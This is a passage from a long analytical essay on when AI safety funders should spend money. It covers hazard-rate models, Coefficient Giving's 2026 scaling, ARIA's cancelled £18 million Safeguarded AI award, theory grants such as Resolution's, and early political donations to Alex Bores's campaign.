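| 5% a year | 1.02 times as good | 1.3 times as good |
| 10% a year | 0.96 | 1.6 |
| 20% a year | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| 30% a year | 0.75 | 4.5 |

Shorter timelines make a funder less selective about quick grants but more selective about slow ones. At a 20% hazard, a quick grant is worth making even if it is 14% worse than the grant it displaces next year, while a six-year project has to be 2.6 times as good as the one it displaces. Spending faster is therefore a poor strategy for a funder whose best available projects are slow.

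If a funder followed the best possible schedule, the last dollar spent this year would be worth as much as the last dollar saved, because otherwise the funder could do better by moving money between years. A small outside donor would then gain nothing by giving sooner. In practice, a funder may want to spend more this year but be unable to.

### Coefficient Giving in 2026

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is spending much faster than it did two years ago. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Payments rise more slowly than commitments because some grants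 run for years. Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years, and Redwood Research's grant of at least $70 million covers two.

A change of forecast could justify an increase of this size. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median forecast from 2040 to 2030 multiplies the best spending rate by 1.4 if safety is easy, 2.5 if it is of medium difficulty and more than 4 if it is hard. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites shorter timelines as the first reason for speed. The evidence given in the post is rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI that writes code on its own, record revenue growth at AI companies and the writer's daily use of AI. But the writer adds that most of the work would be worth doing under long timelines too.

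The second reason does not depend on when AI arrives. Coefficient Giving thinks a wave of new philanthropic money may reach the field, and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. They need time to hire and plan, so according to the post, money is worth more to them now than in two years.

Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly, but at Coefficient Giving, staff time is the main obstacle to doing more. Its staff explain in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. To save time, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. It approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

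A shortage of staff also changes the bar. Suppose a saved dollar is worth 1, and an investigator has time for only one of two grants. A $500,000 grant worth 2 per dollar gains $500,000 over saving the money. A $20 million grant worth only 1.2 per dollar gains $4 million, eight times as much for the same hours of work. When hours are scarcer than money, large grants can add more value even if they do less good per dollar. Of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has made for global catastrophic risks, most came in 2026. An outside donor with time to investigate small projects may find unfunded ones well above the bar.

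### Urgency from timelines and urgency from new money

Much of the expected new funding would come from AI wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. That would be about forty times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted on 26 November that Anthropic had since gone public. A listing doesn't lead to grants at once, because employees usually have to wait some months before they can sell shares, and then have to decide where to give.

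New money lowers the value of the last dollar granted in later years, because other donors will already have paid for the best projects. For example, in Cook and Corlouer's model, adding $400 million to the assumed $4 billion for AI safety raised U from 0.317 to 0.332, or 3.75 percentage points per billion. With $40 billion, U was 0.668, so the extra $36 billion added only about one point per billion. The average dollar of that $36 billion raised U about a quarter as much as the average dollar of the $400 million.

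In their main model, the fund grows smoothly and no large donors arrive suddenly. After preliminary tests with new donors, they doubted that such arrivals would change their advice much. But they can greatly change the value of a single grant. The following bars again assume a 7% return, with 1 being the value of the last dollar spent this year.

| Arrival hazard | Last dollar buys as much next year | Last dollar buys 30% less next year |
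|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 20% a year | 0.86 | 0.60 |

A funder who thinks AI is decades away should still spend quickly if more funding will arrive later. Without that future funding, the only reason to spend quickly is the chance that AI arrives in any given year, and at 2% a year that chance is too low to outweigh the return from investing the money.

The urgency that comes from short timelines is a reason to fund work whose results people can use soon. The wave of later funding is a reason to fund new organisations and the training of managers and grantmakers now, since these raise the value of the money that arrives later.

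Suppose a $1 million grant now creates an organisation that can use $10 million well in 2028, when the money would otherwise go to projects half as good. The gain is equivalent to $5 million. If there is a 50% chance that the $10 million becomes available, and an independent 30% chance that AI arrives before the work is in use, the grant is worth $1.75 million. If the chance of early AI rises to 60%, the grant is worth $1 million, just covering its cost. Shorter timelines therefore reduce the value of this grant, which a funder who marks every grant as urgent would miss.

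These two chances are probably related. Much of the new money comes from the value of AI companies, which is likely to be highest when AI is advancing fast and little time is left. Suppose AI arrives too early in half of the cases where the money comes and in a tenth of the cases where it doesn't. The overall chance of AI arriving too early is still 30%, but the grant is now worth $1.25 million.

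Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how exposed safety funding is to such a crash. One commenter cites a 10% estimate from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that established funders, as well as AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied to AI.

Another commenter suggests that this may be fine, because funding would be worth much less after a crash. It would be less urgent, but if the crash came from slower AI progress, slow projects would be more likely to finish in time, and funders would have lost the money for them. A funder can protect that work by selling some AI shares early or paying for several years of it in advance.

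## Research overtaken by AI progress: ARIA's cancelled £18 million award

Paying for several years of work in advance protects a project from a market crash, but it commits the money to a plan that faster AI progress may make obsolete. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, faced this problem in late 2025 with an £18 million AI safety award and cancelled the award before choosing a recipient.

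The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme running from 2024 to 2027. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by the programme's first director, argued that testing an AI system gives little assurance, because testers can try only some of the situations it will meet. Dalrymple wanted AI to run systems such as an electricity grid only with a mathematical proof of safety, an arrangement he called a gatekeeper. Experts and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid and define which outcomes are unsafe. Another AI system would then search for a proof that, if the model is right, the chance of an unsafe outcome stays below a set limit. A small, simple program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

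ARIA split the work into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 builds the toolkit, which includes a language for writing the models and safety requirements, software that stores them and checks proofs, and ways for people to review the results. Technical Area 2, machine learning, would supply the AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers. Technical Area 3 would apply all this to energy, supply chains and other industries.

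### What the £18 million would have bought

ARIA began looking for a machine learning team in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024). In April 2025 it offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA's call for those proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened in June. One British non-profit would receive the whole £18 million and work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. It needed world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million promised by other funders.

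The April call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), listed four things for the team to develop:

- AI that turns human knowledge into mathematical models people can inspect
- AI that draws correct conclusions from those models quickly enough to be useful
- AI that verifies whether a proposed action is safe
- a way to train controllers that perform well within safety limits, with a backup controller for when verification fails

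The team would have built its system mostly by giving frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, further training for each job. General improvements in those models would therefore have helped the team, but also everyone who didn't have its system.

### The cancellation

ARIA made the cancellation public on 28 November 2025 in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now expected that many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive soon without the award, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began.

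Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. By January, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), Dalrymple was predicting that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. By then, the team would have been less than a year into its two-year grant.

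The interview gives no figure for the value the award had lost. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis mentions billions of pounds, but that is the possible value of fully deploying one application, such as a system for balancing the grid. The "more likely than not" estimate doesn't measure that loss either, because the chance of choosing nobody also depended on the applicants. ARIA had already warned in April that it might fund no team if none met its high bar.

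Nobody can check the judgement directly either, since no team did the work. The closest evidence is a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cites in a later call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). In each task, a model gets a formal description of what a program must do and has to write the program with a proof that it does so. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. This supports Dalrymple's view for one part of the award, proving things about software. It is much weaker evidence about modelling a power grid or training a safe controller for one, because the tasks start from a finished description.

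### Late results and redundant results

Faster AI progress can make a result late, so that AI arrives before anyone can use the result. In the formula from the first section, this lowers R, the chance that the result is in use before the deadline. Faster progress can also make a result redundant, because general AI systems can already do the same job even though the result is ready in time. This lowers W, the value of ready work, even if R is 100%.

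A result can become redundant long before transformative AI arrives. If AGI came in 2050, the expert panel's median year, a proof-finding system finished in 2027 would precede it by more than two decades, but general models might match the system in 2028. A funder who looks only at AGI forecasts would miss this risk, because redundancy depends on when AI gains the particular ability the grant pays for.

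If a safety measure is late, people face the danger without it, whereas if it is redundant, they are protected anyway and the loss is money and researchers' time. Faster work can completely rescue a project that would otherwise be late, but it only gives a longer head start to one that general AI will soon match.

Dalrymple cancelled the award because he considered the work redundant. Timing affected what he wanted to fund instead. He said the programme needed to have an impact sooner because there was less time before AI changes society, and he favoured information technology because feedback comes faster there.

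### A model of the shrinking gap

ARIA had asked applicants for most of the information a funder needs to estimate redundancy. Applicants had to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed, then predict the results after two years, taking general AI improvements into account. The award's contribution is the difference between what the team would build and what would be available without the award.

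An invented example shows how quickly that gap can close. Suppose general models can complete 20 of 100 verification tasks at the start of 2026, and the team's system will complete 80 at the end of 2027 and stay at that level. The last column of the table adds up the system's lead over time, so a lead of 10 tasks for one year counts as 10.

| Yearly gain of general models | Their score at the end of 2027 | The system's lead | Years until they catch up | Lead added up over time |
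|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 30 | 50 | 10 | 250 |
| 10 tasks | 40 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 20 tasks | 60 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 tasks | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If general models gain 20 tasks a year instead of 10, the lead at the end of 2027 halves. But the total lead over time falls by seven eighths, because the smaller lead also disappears sooner.

The column to use depends on the application. The total over time is the better measure for a tool that saves an electricity company money every day. But if people need a safety measure at one moment, such as when an AI company hands its research over to AI, only the lead at that moment matters. A lead of 40 in 2027 would not help at the handover if general models had caught up by then.

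The table understates the lead of a team that can keep improving its system as frontier models improve. Suppose the team's training always lets a model complete half of the tasks it would otherwise fail. If general models score 40, the team's system scores 70, a lead of 30. The lead falls to 20 when general models score 60, and to 10 when they score 80. This is a slower decline than the table shows, but someone has to repeat the training for each new model, and ARIA's money would have run out in 2027.

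Uncertainty about the speed of progress also favours the award. If yearly gains of 10, 20 and 30 tasks are equally likely, the average total in the last column is 30, three times the total for the middle case. Most of that value comes from the possibility that progress is slower than expected, which a funder would miss by using only the most likely forecast.

Lateness and redundancy can both reduce a grant's value at once. Suppose faster progress lowers the chance that the system is in use before the deadline from 90% to 70%, and lowers its lead at that point from 40 to 20. The expected lead then falls from 36 (90% of 40) to 14 (70% of 20). A funder who adjusted only for redundancy would estimate 18, and one who adjusted only for lateness would estimate 28, twice what it should be.

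### Why the toolkit gained value

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million to broadening the toolkit and delivering it faster. The original toolkit was mainly for proving properties of controllers for physical systems. The new one should also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents working together.

Better general models make this toolkit more useful because they make proofs, its most important input, easier to produce. Verifying seL4, an operating system core with only 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. If AI can find such proofs quickly, there will be far more of them to store and check, and more safety requirements for people to review. The requirements matter more as proofs become routine, because proving the wrong requirement does not make a system safe.

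To show both effects with the invented scores, suppose the toolkit is worth one unit for each task that general models can complete, and the machine learning award is worth one unit for each task by which its system leads them. If general models gain 10 tasks a year, both projects are worth 40 units at the end of 2027. If they gain 20 a year, the award's value is halved to 20 units and the toolkit's rises by half to 60.

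Dalrymple expects a further benefit if AI companies use the toolkit to train their models. A proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary software tests because a proof has to cover every case. Models trained this way would be better at using the toolkit, which would make it even more valuable.

The toolkit could still arrive too late. Under the 2025 schedule, its software would be finished in August or September 2027, and Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts arrives before 2028. Parts of the toolkit could also become redundant, since AI agents that write good software can also write databases and user interfaces. The proof checker and the tools for human review are probably the least likely to become redundant, because people need them when they don't want to take an AI system's output on trust.

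### The programme in 2026

By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become its technical adviser. ARIA had also dropped the next stage of Technical Area 3, on which it had planned to spend £8.4 million (ARIA, 2024). That stage would have shown companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone through a general chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The planned work was closer to late than redundant, because nobody else had supplied the demonstration but companies had already made the choice it was meant to influence.

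Ammann also gives another reason for the new direction, which is that she now thinks a timely international agreement is less likely. The original plan relied on countries and companies agreeing to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, for up to 15 years if necessary. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. That shift would have lowered the value of the machine learning award even if general models had not improved, so this case cannot show how much of the loss came from redundancy.

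The applications money now goes mainly to cybersecurity, where better AI makes attacks easier and software with proven protections more valuable. In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for three to six teams to build such software and one team to try to break it. One possibility, which Dalrymple suggested in 2025, is a firewall for power grids and water systems that now send their signals over the internet. According to a newer version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has accepted further proposals since September and reviews them every quarter.

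ARIA designed these grants to keep up with AI progress. Each team spends six weeks building and proving a piece of software, attackers spend the seventh looking for flaws, and in the eighth the team and ARIA choose the next target. If general models gain 20 tasks a year, they gain about 3 in eight weeks, compared with 40 over the two years of the cancelled award. An eight-week target is therefore much less likely than a two-year one to become redundant before the team reaches it.

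This works for software that a small team can finish in six weeks. The mathematical language underneath the toolkit takes years to develop, and Ammann calls that part of the programme a long-horizon bet. ARIA still has to guess what general AI will be able to do by the time that work is ready.

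## Theoretical alignment grants when AI may speed up the research

Theoretical alignment research is the usual example of safety work with a long maturity lag. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want, including in situations nobody has tested. Theorists look for general reasons to expect that a system will do this, such as a proof that a training method leads to safe behaviour under certain assumptions. Someone then has to test the idea on real models, and an AI company has to adopt it. According to Resolution, a new nonprofit in the field, no existing alignment theory nonprofit has yet affected how companies build their most advanced models.

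Short timelines make theoretical alignment research look like a poor use of money. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a ten-year project has an 11% chance of finishing first. Two organisations that worry about running out of time have responded in opposite ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cut back its research and turned to policy, while Coefficient Giving made its largest ever AI safety grant to a group that wants to speed up theoretical research.

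### MIRI's turn from research to policy

MIRI, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, concentrated on the mathematical foundations of agents from 2013, and on research that needed more engineering from 2017 to 2020. MIRI (2024) then made policy and communications its top focus in its strategy statement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of frontier AI for a very long time. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aims to convince major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

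A member of MIRI's communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that the institute still did some alignment research, though much less than before. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) had two teams working to stop the race to superintelligence, one for communications and one for governance. It has continued this work, and in October 2026 it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international coordination on AI.

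In the formula from the first section, research can only raise R, the chance that a result is in use before AI arrives, while a halt changes the arrival dates, p(T). Shortening the ten-year project to eight years would raise its chance of finishing in time from 11% to 17%. A campaign that created a 10% chance of an immediate halt lasting at least ten years would instead raise it to 20% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 11%), provided somebody continued the research during the halt. Nobody knows whether any campaign can achieve that, but the comparison shows why an organisation might switch from research to campaigning even if it still thinks theory is necessary.

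MIRI's pessimism also rests on how hard it thinks alignment is, so a funder can share its timelines without agreeing that research is hopeless. The switch hasn't attracted much money. MIRI set a $6 million goal for its December 2025 fundraiser and reports receiving $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds.

### $170 million for faster theory

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment, founded Resolution in June 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement of its grant to July. Coefficient Giving confirmed the money six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing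 power the work needs. Coefficient Giving can therefore hold back the $52 million until it knows more, but neither condition depends on whether the research is producing results.

Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants stronger grounds for confidence that it will be safe than tests on existing models can give. One aim is a guarantee that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level as training time and data increase. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to do so. It hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

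Resolution expects to have 40–80 staff two years after its launch. It gives no date for results, but calls changing frontier AI within two or three years an immense challenge. To meet that challenge, it plans to automate much of the research and put several theoretical approaches in one organisation. Separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would manage only six exchanges in three years.

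The mathematics institute that Coefficient Giving approved in 12 days is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Its scientific director, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in July 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced AI. The $10 million is start-up money, and Jackson notes in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that MAISI is still looking for other funders.

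The first full research semester starts in January 2027, so even if it is very productive, its first results would come in the year when Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI plans to save time by publishing through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long. Tsimerman also said that MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped" by someone who solved the problem before it opened.

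Resolution argues that AI progress makes this the right time to start, while ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because of the same progress. The two decisions are compatible because ARIA would have paid for an ability that general AI was about to have anyway, and Resolution wants to use that ability on a problem that may remain unsolved.

### Leaving the questions to later AI

If AI will soon do research well, a funder might prefer to wait for it. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of work on a question by 100 before anyone needs the answer. Under the logarithmic rule from the first section, an additional unit of work today is then worth about a hundredth as much as it would be without that increase. Since there are far more open questions about advanced AI than people to study them, researchers should work on those that somebody has to answer before the extra capacity arrives, and postpone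 the rest.

On this view, research on aligning superintelligent AI should mostly be postponed, along with research on space governance and laws for living alongside superintelligent agents. Making the AI systems of the next few years trustworthy enough to help with harder problems needs to come first, because all the postponed work depends on it. Supporters of waiting guess that a hundredfold increase in capacity for this kind of research is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

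The argument is much weaker if the extra work might not come in time. If there is a 50% chance of 100 times as much work and a 50% chance of no extra work, a unit of work today keeps about half its value (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505). If the chance of extra work is 90%, it keeps 11%. A theory grant that looked three times as good as its best alternative before this adjustment would still be the better choice in the first case, but not in the second.

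It is hard to be more than 90% sure that someone will answer the theoretical questions in time. AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. People may need answers early enough to persuade others of them. Safety researchers may also lack access to the best models, which is one reason Resolution wants to be large enough to afford strong security. But if AI progress becomes extremely fast, questions that are hard today may become so easy that someone is almost certain to answer them in time.

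The same numbers can also guide how a funder divides a budget. If returns are logarithmic and two questions are equally important, the funder should fund half as much work on a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant as on one with no such chance, and still a tenth as much if the chance is 90%.

A grantee can also design the work for the case where AI doesn't help with the research. That case is probably more dangerous, but it is unclear whether one more research project would achieve more in it. If so, the simple percentages above understate the grant's value.

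### What a two-year head start is worth

Suppose a theoretical problem needs ten years of human work, and after two years AI can do this work four times as fast as humans. Nobody will work on the problem before then unless a funder pays for it. Without a grant, AI starts after two years and needs another 2.5, so the problem is solved after 4.5 years. A two-year grant leaves eight years of human work, which AI does in two, so the problem is solved after four years, half a year earlier than without the grant.

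If AI never speeds up the work and other people start on it in year 2, the same grant moves the solution from year 12 to year 10. In general, if AI works s times as fast as people, each year of human work done before the speed-up moves the solution 1/s years earlier.

| AI's speed from year 2 | Solution ready without the grant | With the grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | Year 12 | Year 10 | 2 years |
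| 1.7 times as fast | Year 7.9 | Year 6.7 | 1.2 years |
| 4 times as fast | Year 4.5 | Year 4 | 6 months |
| 100 times as fast | Year 2.1 | Year 2.08 | 1 week |

A grant that saves less time may still improve safety as much or more. If people can use the solution as soon as it is ready, the six months the grant saves matter only if transformative AI arrives between year 4 and year 4.5. If AI arrives earlier, the solution is late with or without the grant, and if it arrives later, the solution is ready either way. Without the speed-up, the grant matters if AI arrives between year 10 and year 12. That period is four times as long, but AI may well arrive before it begins. The next table gives the chance that AI arrives in each period.

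| Arrival hazard | Grant matters, with a fourfold speed-up | Grant matters, without a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| 10% a year | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| 20% a year | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 30% a year | 3.9% | 1.4% |

The speed-up halves the grant's value at a 10% hazard and leaves it unchanged at about 19%. At 30%, it nearly triples the value, because a ten-year problem is very unlikely to be solved in time without AI help. If two funders expect the same speed-up, the one with longer timelines therefore has more reason to leave theory to later AI.

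For a grant made at the end of 2026, the critical half-year is the first half of 2031. According to Metaculus's February forecast, AGI has about a 3% chance of arriving in that period. Whether that chance of making the difference justifies the grant depends on how much a solution is worth, and 3% is a large chance if a solution would prevent an otherwise likely catastrophe.

The table holds the start of the speed-up fixed, but someone who expects transformative AI earlier will usually expect AI researchers earlier too. The most important forecast is then the gap between the two events. In the example, AI needs two years to finish the problem with the grant and 2.5 years without it, so the grant matters if the gap is between 2 and 2.5 years, whenever the speed-up begins. If the gap is one year, AI can do only four of the ten years of work, and people have to do the other six beforehand. One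 two-year project isn't enough, but three at once would be, if the problem can be split.

A funder can also pay for better automation instead of the research itself. If two years of preparation raised AI's speed from four times that of people to five times, AI would finish in year 4, the same date as with two years of direct research. If the preparation raised the speed to six times, AI would finish four months earlier. This is part of the case for Resolution, which plans to share its automation tools with other safety organisations where it can. Better tools would then speed up work on many problems, rather than only the one that direct research advances.

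### Work that has to come first

So far, the example treats all ten years of work as equally easy to automate. But theory may depend on a smaller amount of work that people have to do themselves, such as deciding what to prove and recognising whether an answer is useful. The mathematician Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people can't separate mathematical answers from understanding, because without understanding they can't work out what to ask. If a funder postpones all theory until AI can do it, there may then be nobody able to tell the AI what to do.

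Suppose two of the ten years are work that AI cannot speed up and that people can do before or after the rest. Without a grant, AI does the other eight years of work in two years and people then need another two, so the solution is ready in year 6. A grant that pays people to do their two years of work in advance brings this forward to year 4. A grant that instead pays for two years of the work AI can speed up brings it forward only to year 5.5. At a 20% arrival hazard, the first grant has a 15% chance of making the difference and the second has a 3% chance, although both pay for two years of theory.

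Checking ideas may be the hardest part of the research to hand over to AI. Resolution plans to screen AI's ideas with both theory and experiments. Suppose 20% of the ideas are right, and a test passes every right idea and a tenth of the wrong ones. After one test, 29% of the remaining ideas are wrong. After a second test whose errors are independent of the first's, only 4% are wrong. If the second test passes the same wrong ideas as the first, 29% are still wrong, and later work will build on those errors.

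People who have worked on a problem are also better at judging an AI's work on it, much as experienced programmers are better at hiring programmers. Resolution wants to record how its researchers choose between ideas so that AI models can learn from their judgement. This work loses little of its value if AI later takes over the research, because it helps make that possible. A funder who accepts the case for waiting can therefore still support it.

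These arguments don't justify every theory grant. People can often develop concepts and methods of checking by working on a small version of a problem, without trying to solve all of it. If two years of human work are enough to define the problem, a third year spent on proofs is ordinary work and has less value.

### How fast AI does theory in 2026

The best evidence for a large speed-up comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that each solution used about three hours' worth of computing on average. By one count, the results settle 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. For problems like these, a fourfold speed-up is much too low an estimate.

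But the sample overstates AI's ability to do alignment research. The three-hour figure covers only the problems the model solved, and OpenAI obtained only one manuscript for every five or six problems it tried. Mathematicians had also already stated those problems precisely, in some cases long ago. Many of the solutions came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

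Alignment theory has few problems in that form. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. A computer can check that a proof about a simplified model is correct, but not that the model resembles a real AI system. Resolution calls for an experiment even when there is a formal proof.

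Research on AI itself is a closer comparison, although most of it is engineering rather than theory. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If alignment theory sped up by the same factor, a two-year grant would gain 1.2 years, more than twice as much as in the fourfold case. The factor of 1.7 may be too high for theory, because AI companies can measure improvements in their models far more easily than progress on alignment can be measured. It may soon be too low, since it describes AI models from before November 2026.

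Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems it uses are honest. It expects AI to make some mistakes that are very hard to catch, particularly where the research depends on judgement. It also plans to start with people and AI building up results together, more like programmers working with coding agents than like OpenAI's mostly unattended runs, so human speed would limit much of the work.

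Work that needs judgement can limit the overall speed-up even if AI becomes extremely good at proofs. Suppose six of the ten years of work are proofs, which AI does 100 times as fast as people, and the other four are definitions and checking, which AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 4.06 years, which is only about 2.5 times as fast as without AI. A grant that funds two years of work would save the full two years if it went to definitions and checking, but only about a week if it went to proofs.

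## Policy and election grants with a deadline

Elections and legislative sessions set deadlines for much policy work, so a funder may be right to hurry even if AI is far off. An election campaign can't use money that arrives after the polls close, whereas a theory project that loses a year of funding can usually start a year later, provided AI hasn't arrived. The urgency premium measures the value of hurrying as the ratio of a grant's value if made now to its value if made a year later. A premium of 2 means that waiting a year halves the grant's value.

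### The case for giving in 2026

In May 2026, six months before the US midterm elections, the case for giving immediately rested on several opportunities that seemed about to pass. Candidates who cared about AI safety were running for Congress. The Trump administration was still working out its position on AI, and what politicians learned from the 2026 races would influence what they ran on in 2028. Advocacy groups also need years to earn politicians' trust, so they can't build it quickly with money that arrives in 2028. The argument didn't include an estimate of how much more valuable immediate grants would be than later ones.

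California had already passed SB 53, and New York had passed the RAISE Act, which applies to developers of the largest AI models. The version that New York's legislature approved required developers to report safety incidents, follow a safety plan, and hold back any model with an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. The governor signed an altered version in December 2025. Congress could still override such state laws, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes this as a key dispute between the groups that spent money on the midterms.

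Limits on political giving add to the urgency. One person may give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and a donor who misses one election can't give double at the next. Billionaires have the same limit as everyone else, so the expected AI wealth can't replace a large number of ordinary donors. Larger sums can go to super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Most AI safety money can't go to super PACs because charities hold it, and charities may not support candidates and may lobby only a little.

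### What an early donation to Alex Bores was worth

Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for a US House seat in Manhattan. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), published the same day, the alignment researcher Eric Neyman asked readers to donate immediately. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated how much money would raise that chance by one percentage point. The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered.

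- Bores had a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
- An extra vote cost about $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes cost $300,000. Dividing by 1.6 gives about $190,000 per percentage point.
- Money given in 2025 was worth twice as much as money given in 2026, and money given on the first day 2.5 times as much. This lowers the cost to about $95,000 and $75,000.
- A 10% allowance for provoking more spending by opponents raises it again, to $105,000 and $85,000.

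Early money is worth more because it helps a candidate win endorsements. Politicians and unions prefer to endorse someone who can win, and a large early total is evidence of that. It may also keep rivals out of the race. Campaigns report their fundraising every quarter, so Neyman thought a gift on 31 December was much better than one on 1 January. AI has almost no chance of arriving that night, so timelines don't explain the difference.

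The reporting dates made it worthwhile to give even money that Bores would probably return. He could spend a donor's second $3,500 only if he won the primary, and would otherwise refund it. At a 20% chance of winning, its expected cost was $700. But 50–60% of an early gift's value came from making the campaign look strong, and the second $3,500 did that as well as the first. Per dollar of expected cost, the second $3,500 was therefore worth at least 2.5 times as much as the first (0.5/0.2). This advantage ended on 31 March, the last reporting deadline before the primary.

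The premium is one of the weakest numbers in the estimate. Neyman based it on conversations with political operatives. *Epistemic Spot Check*, an independent replication, accepts a factor of two as reasonable but calls it made up, and uses a range from 1.33 to 3. The replication's 50% interval for the cost of one percentage point runs from $36,000 to $380,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of a vote.

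Two months before the primary, Neyman (2026), in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30% but estimated that $3,500 now bought only slightly more than 0.01 percentage points. A full point therefore cost almost $350,000, about four times the $85,000 it cost on the first day. The loss of the early bonus reduced the value of donations by a factor of 2.5. Heavier spending by everyone and new doubts about how much campaign money achieves reduced it by another factor of 2.5, while the closeness of the race increased it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these factors imply a cost of $354,000 per point. More than half of the decline in value was predictable in October, and the rest came from new information.

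### How the candidates did

Bores lost on 23 June. With most votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher had 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. A 20% or 30% chance of winning makes a loss the most likely result, so the defeat is little evidence against Neyman's estimate. If turnout was the 90,000 Neyman expected, the gap was around 3,600 votes, much too large for a few more donations to have decided the race.

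Leading the Future, a super PAC whose funders include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm a16z, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million for him. Neyman's April figure of $700 a vote is for a small donation to the campaign itself and clearly doesn't apply to sums this large. At that rate, $19 million would have bought 27,000 votes, almost a third of the expected turnout. Transformer considers the effect of both sides' spending unclear.

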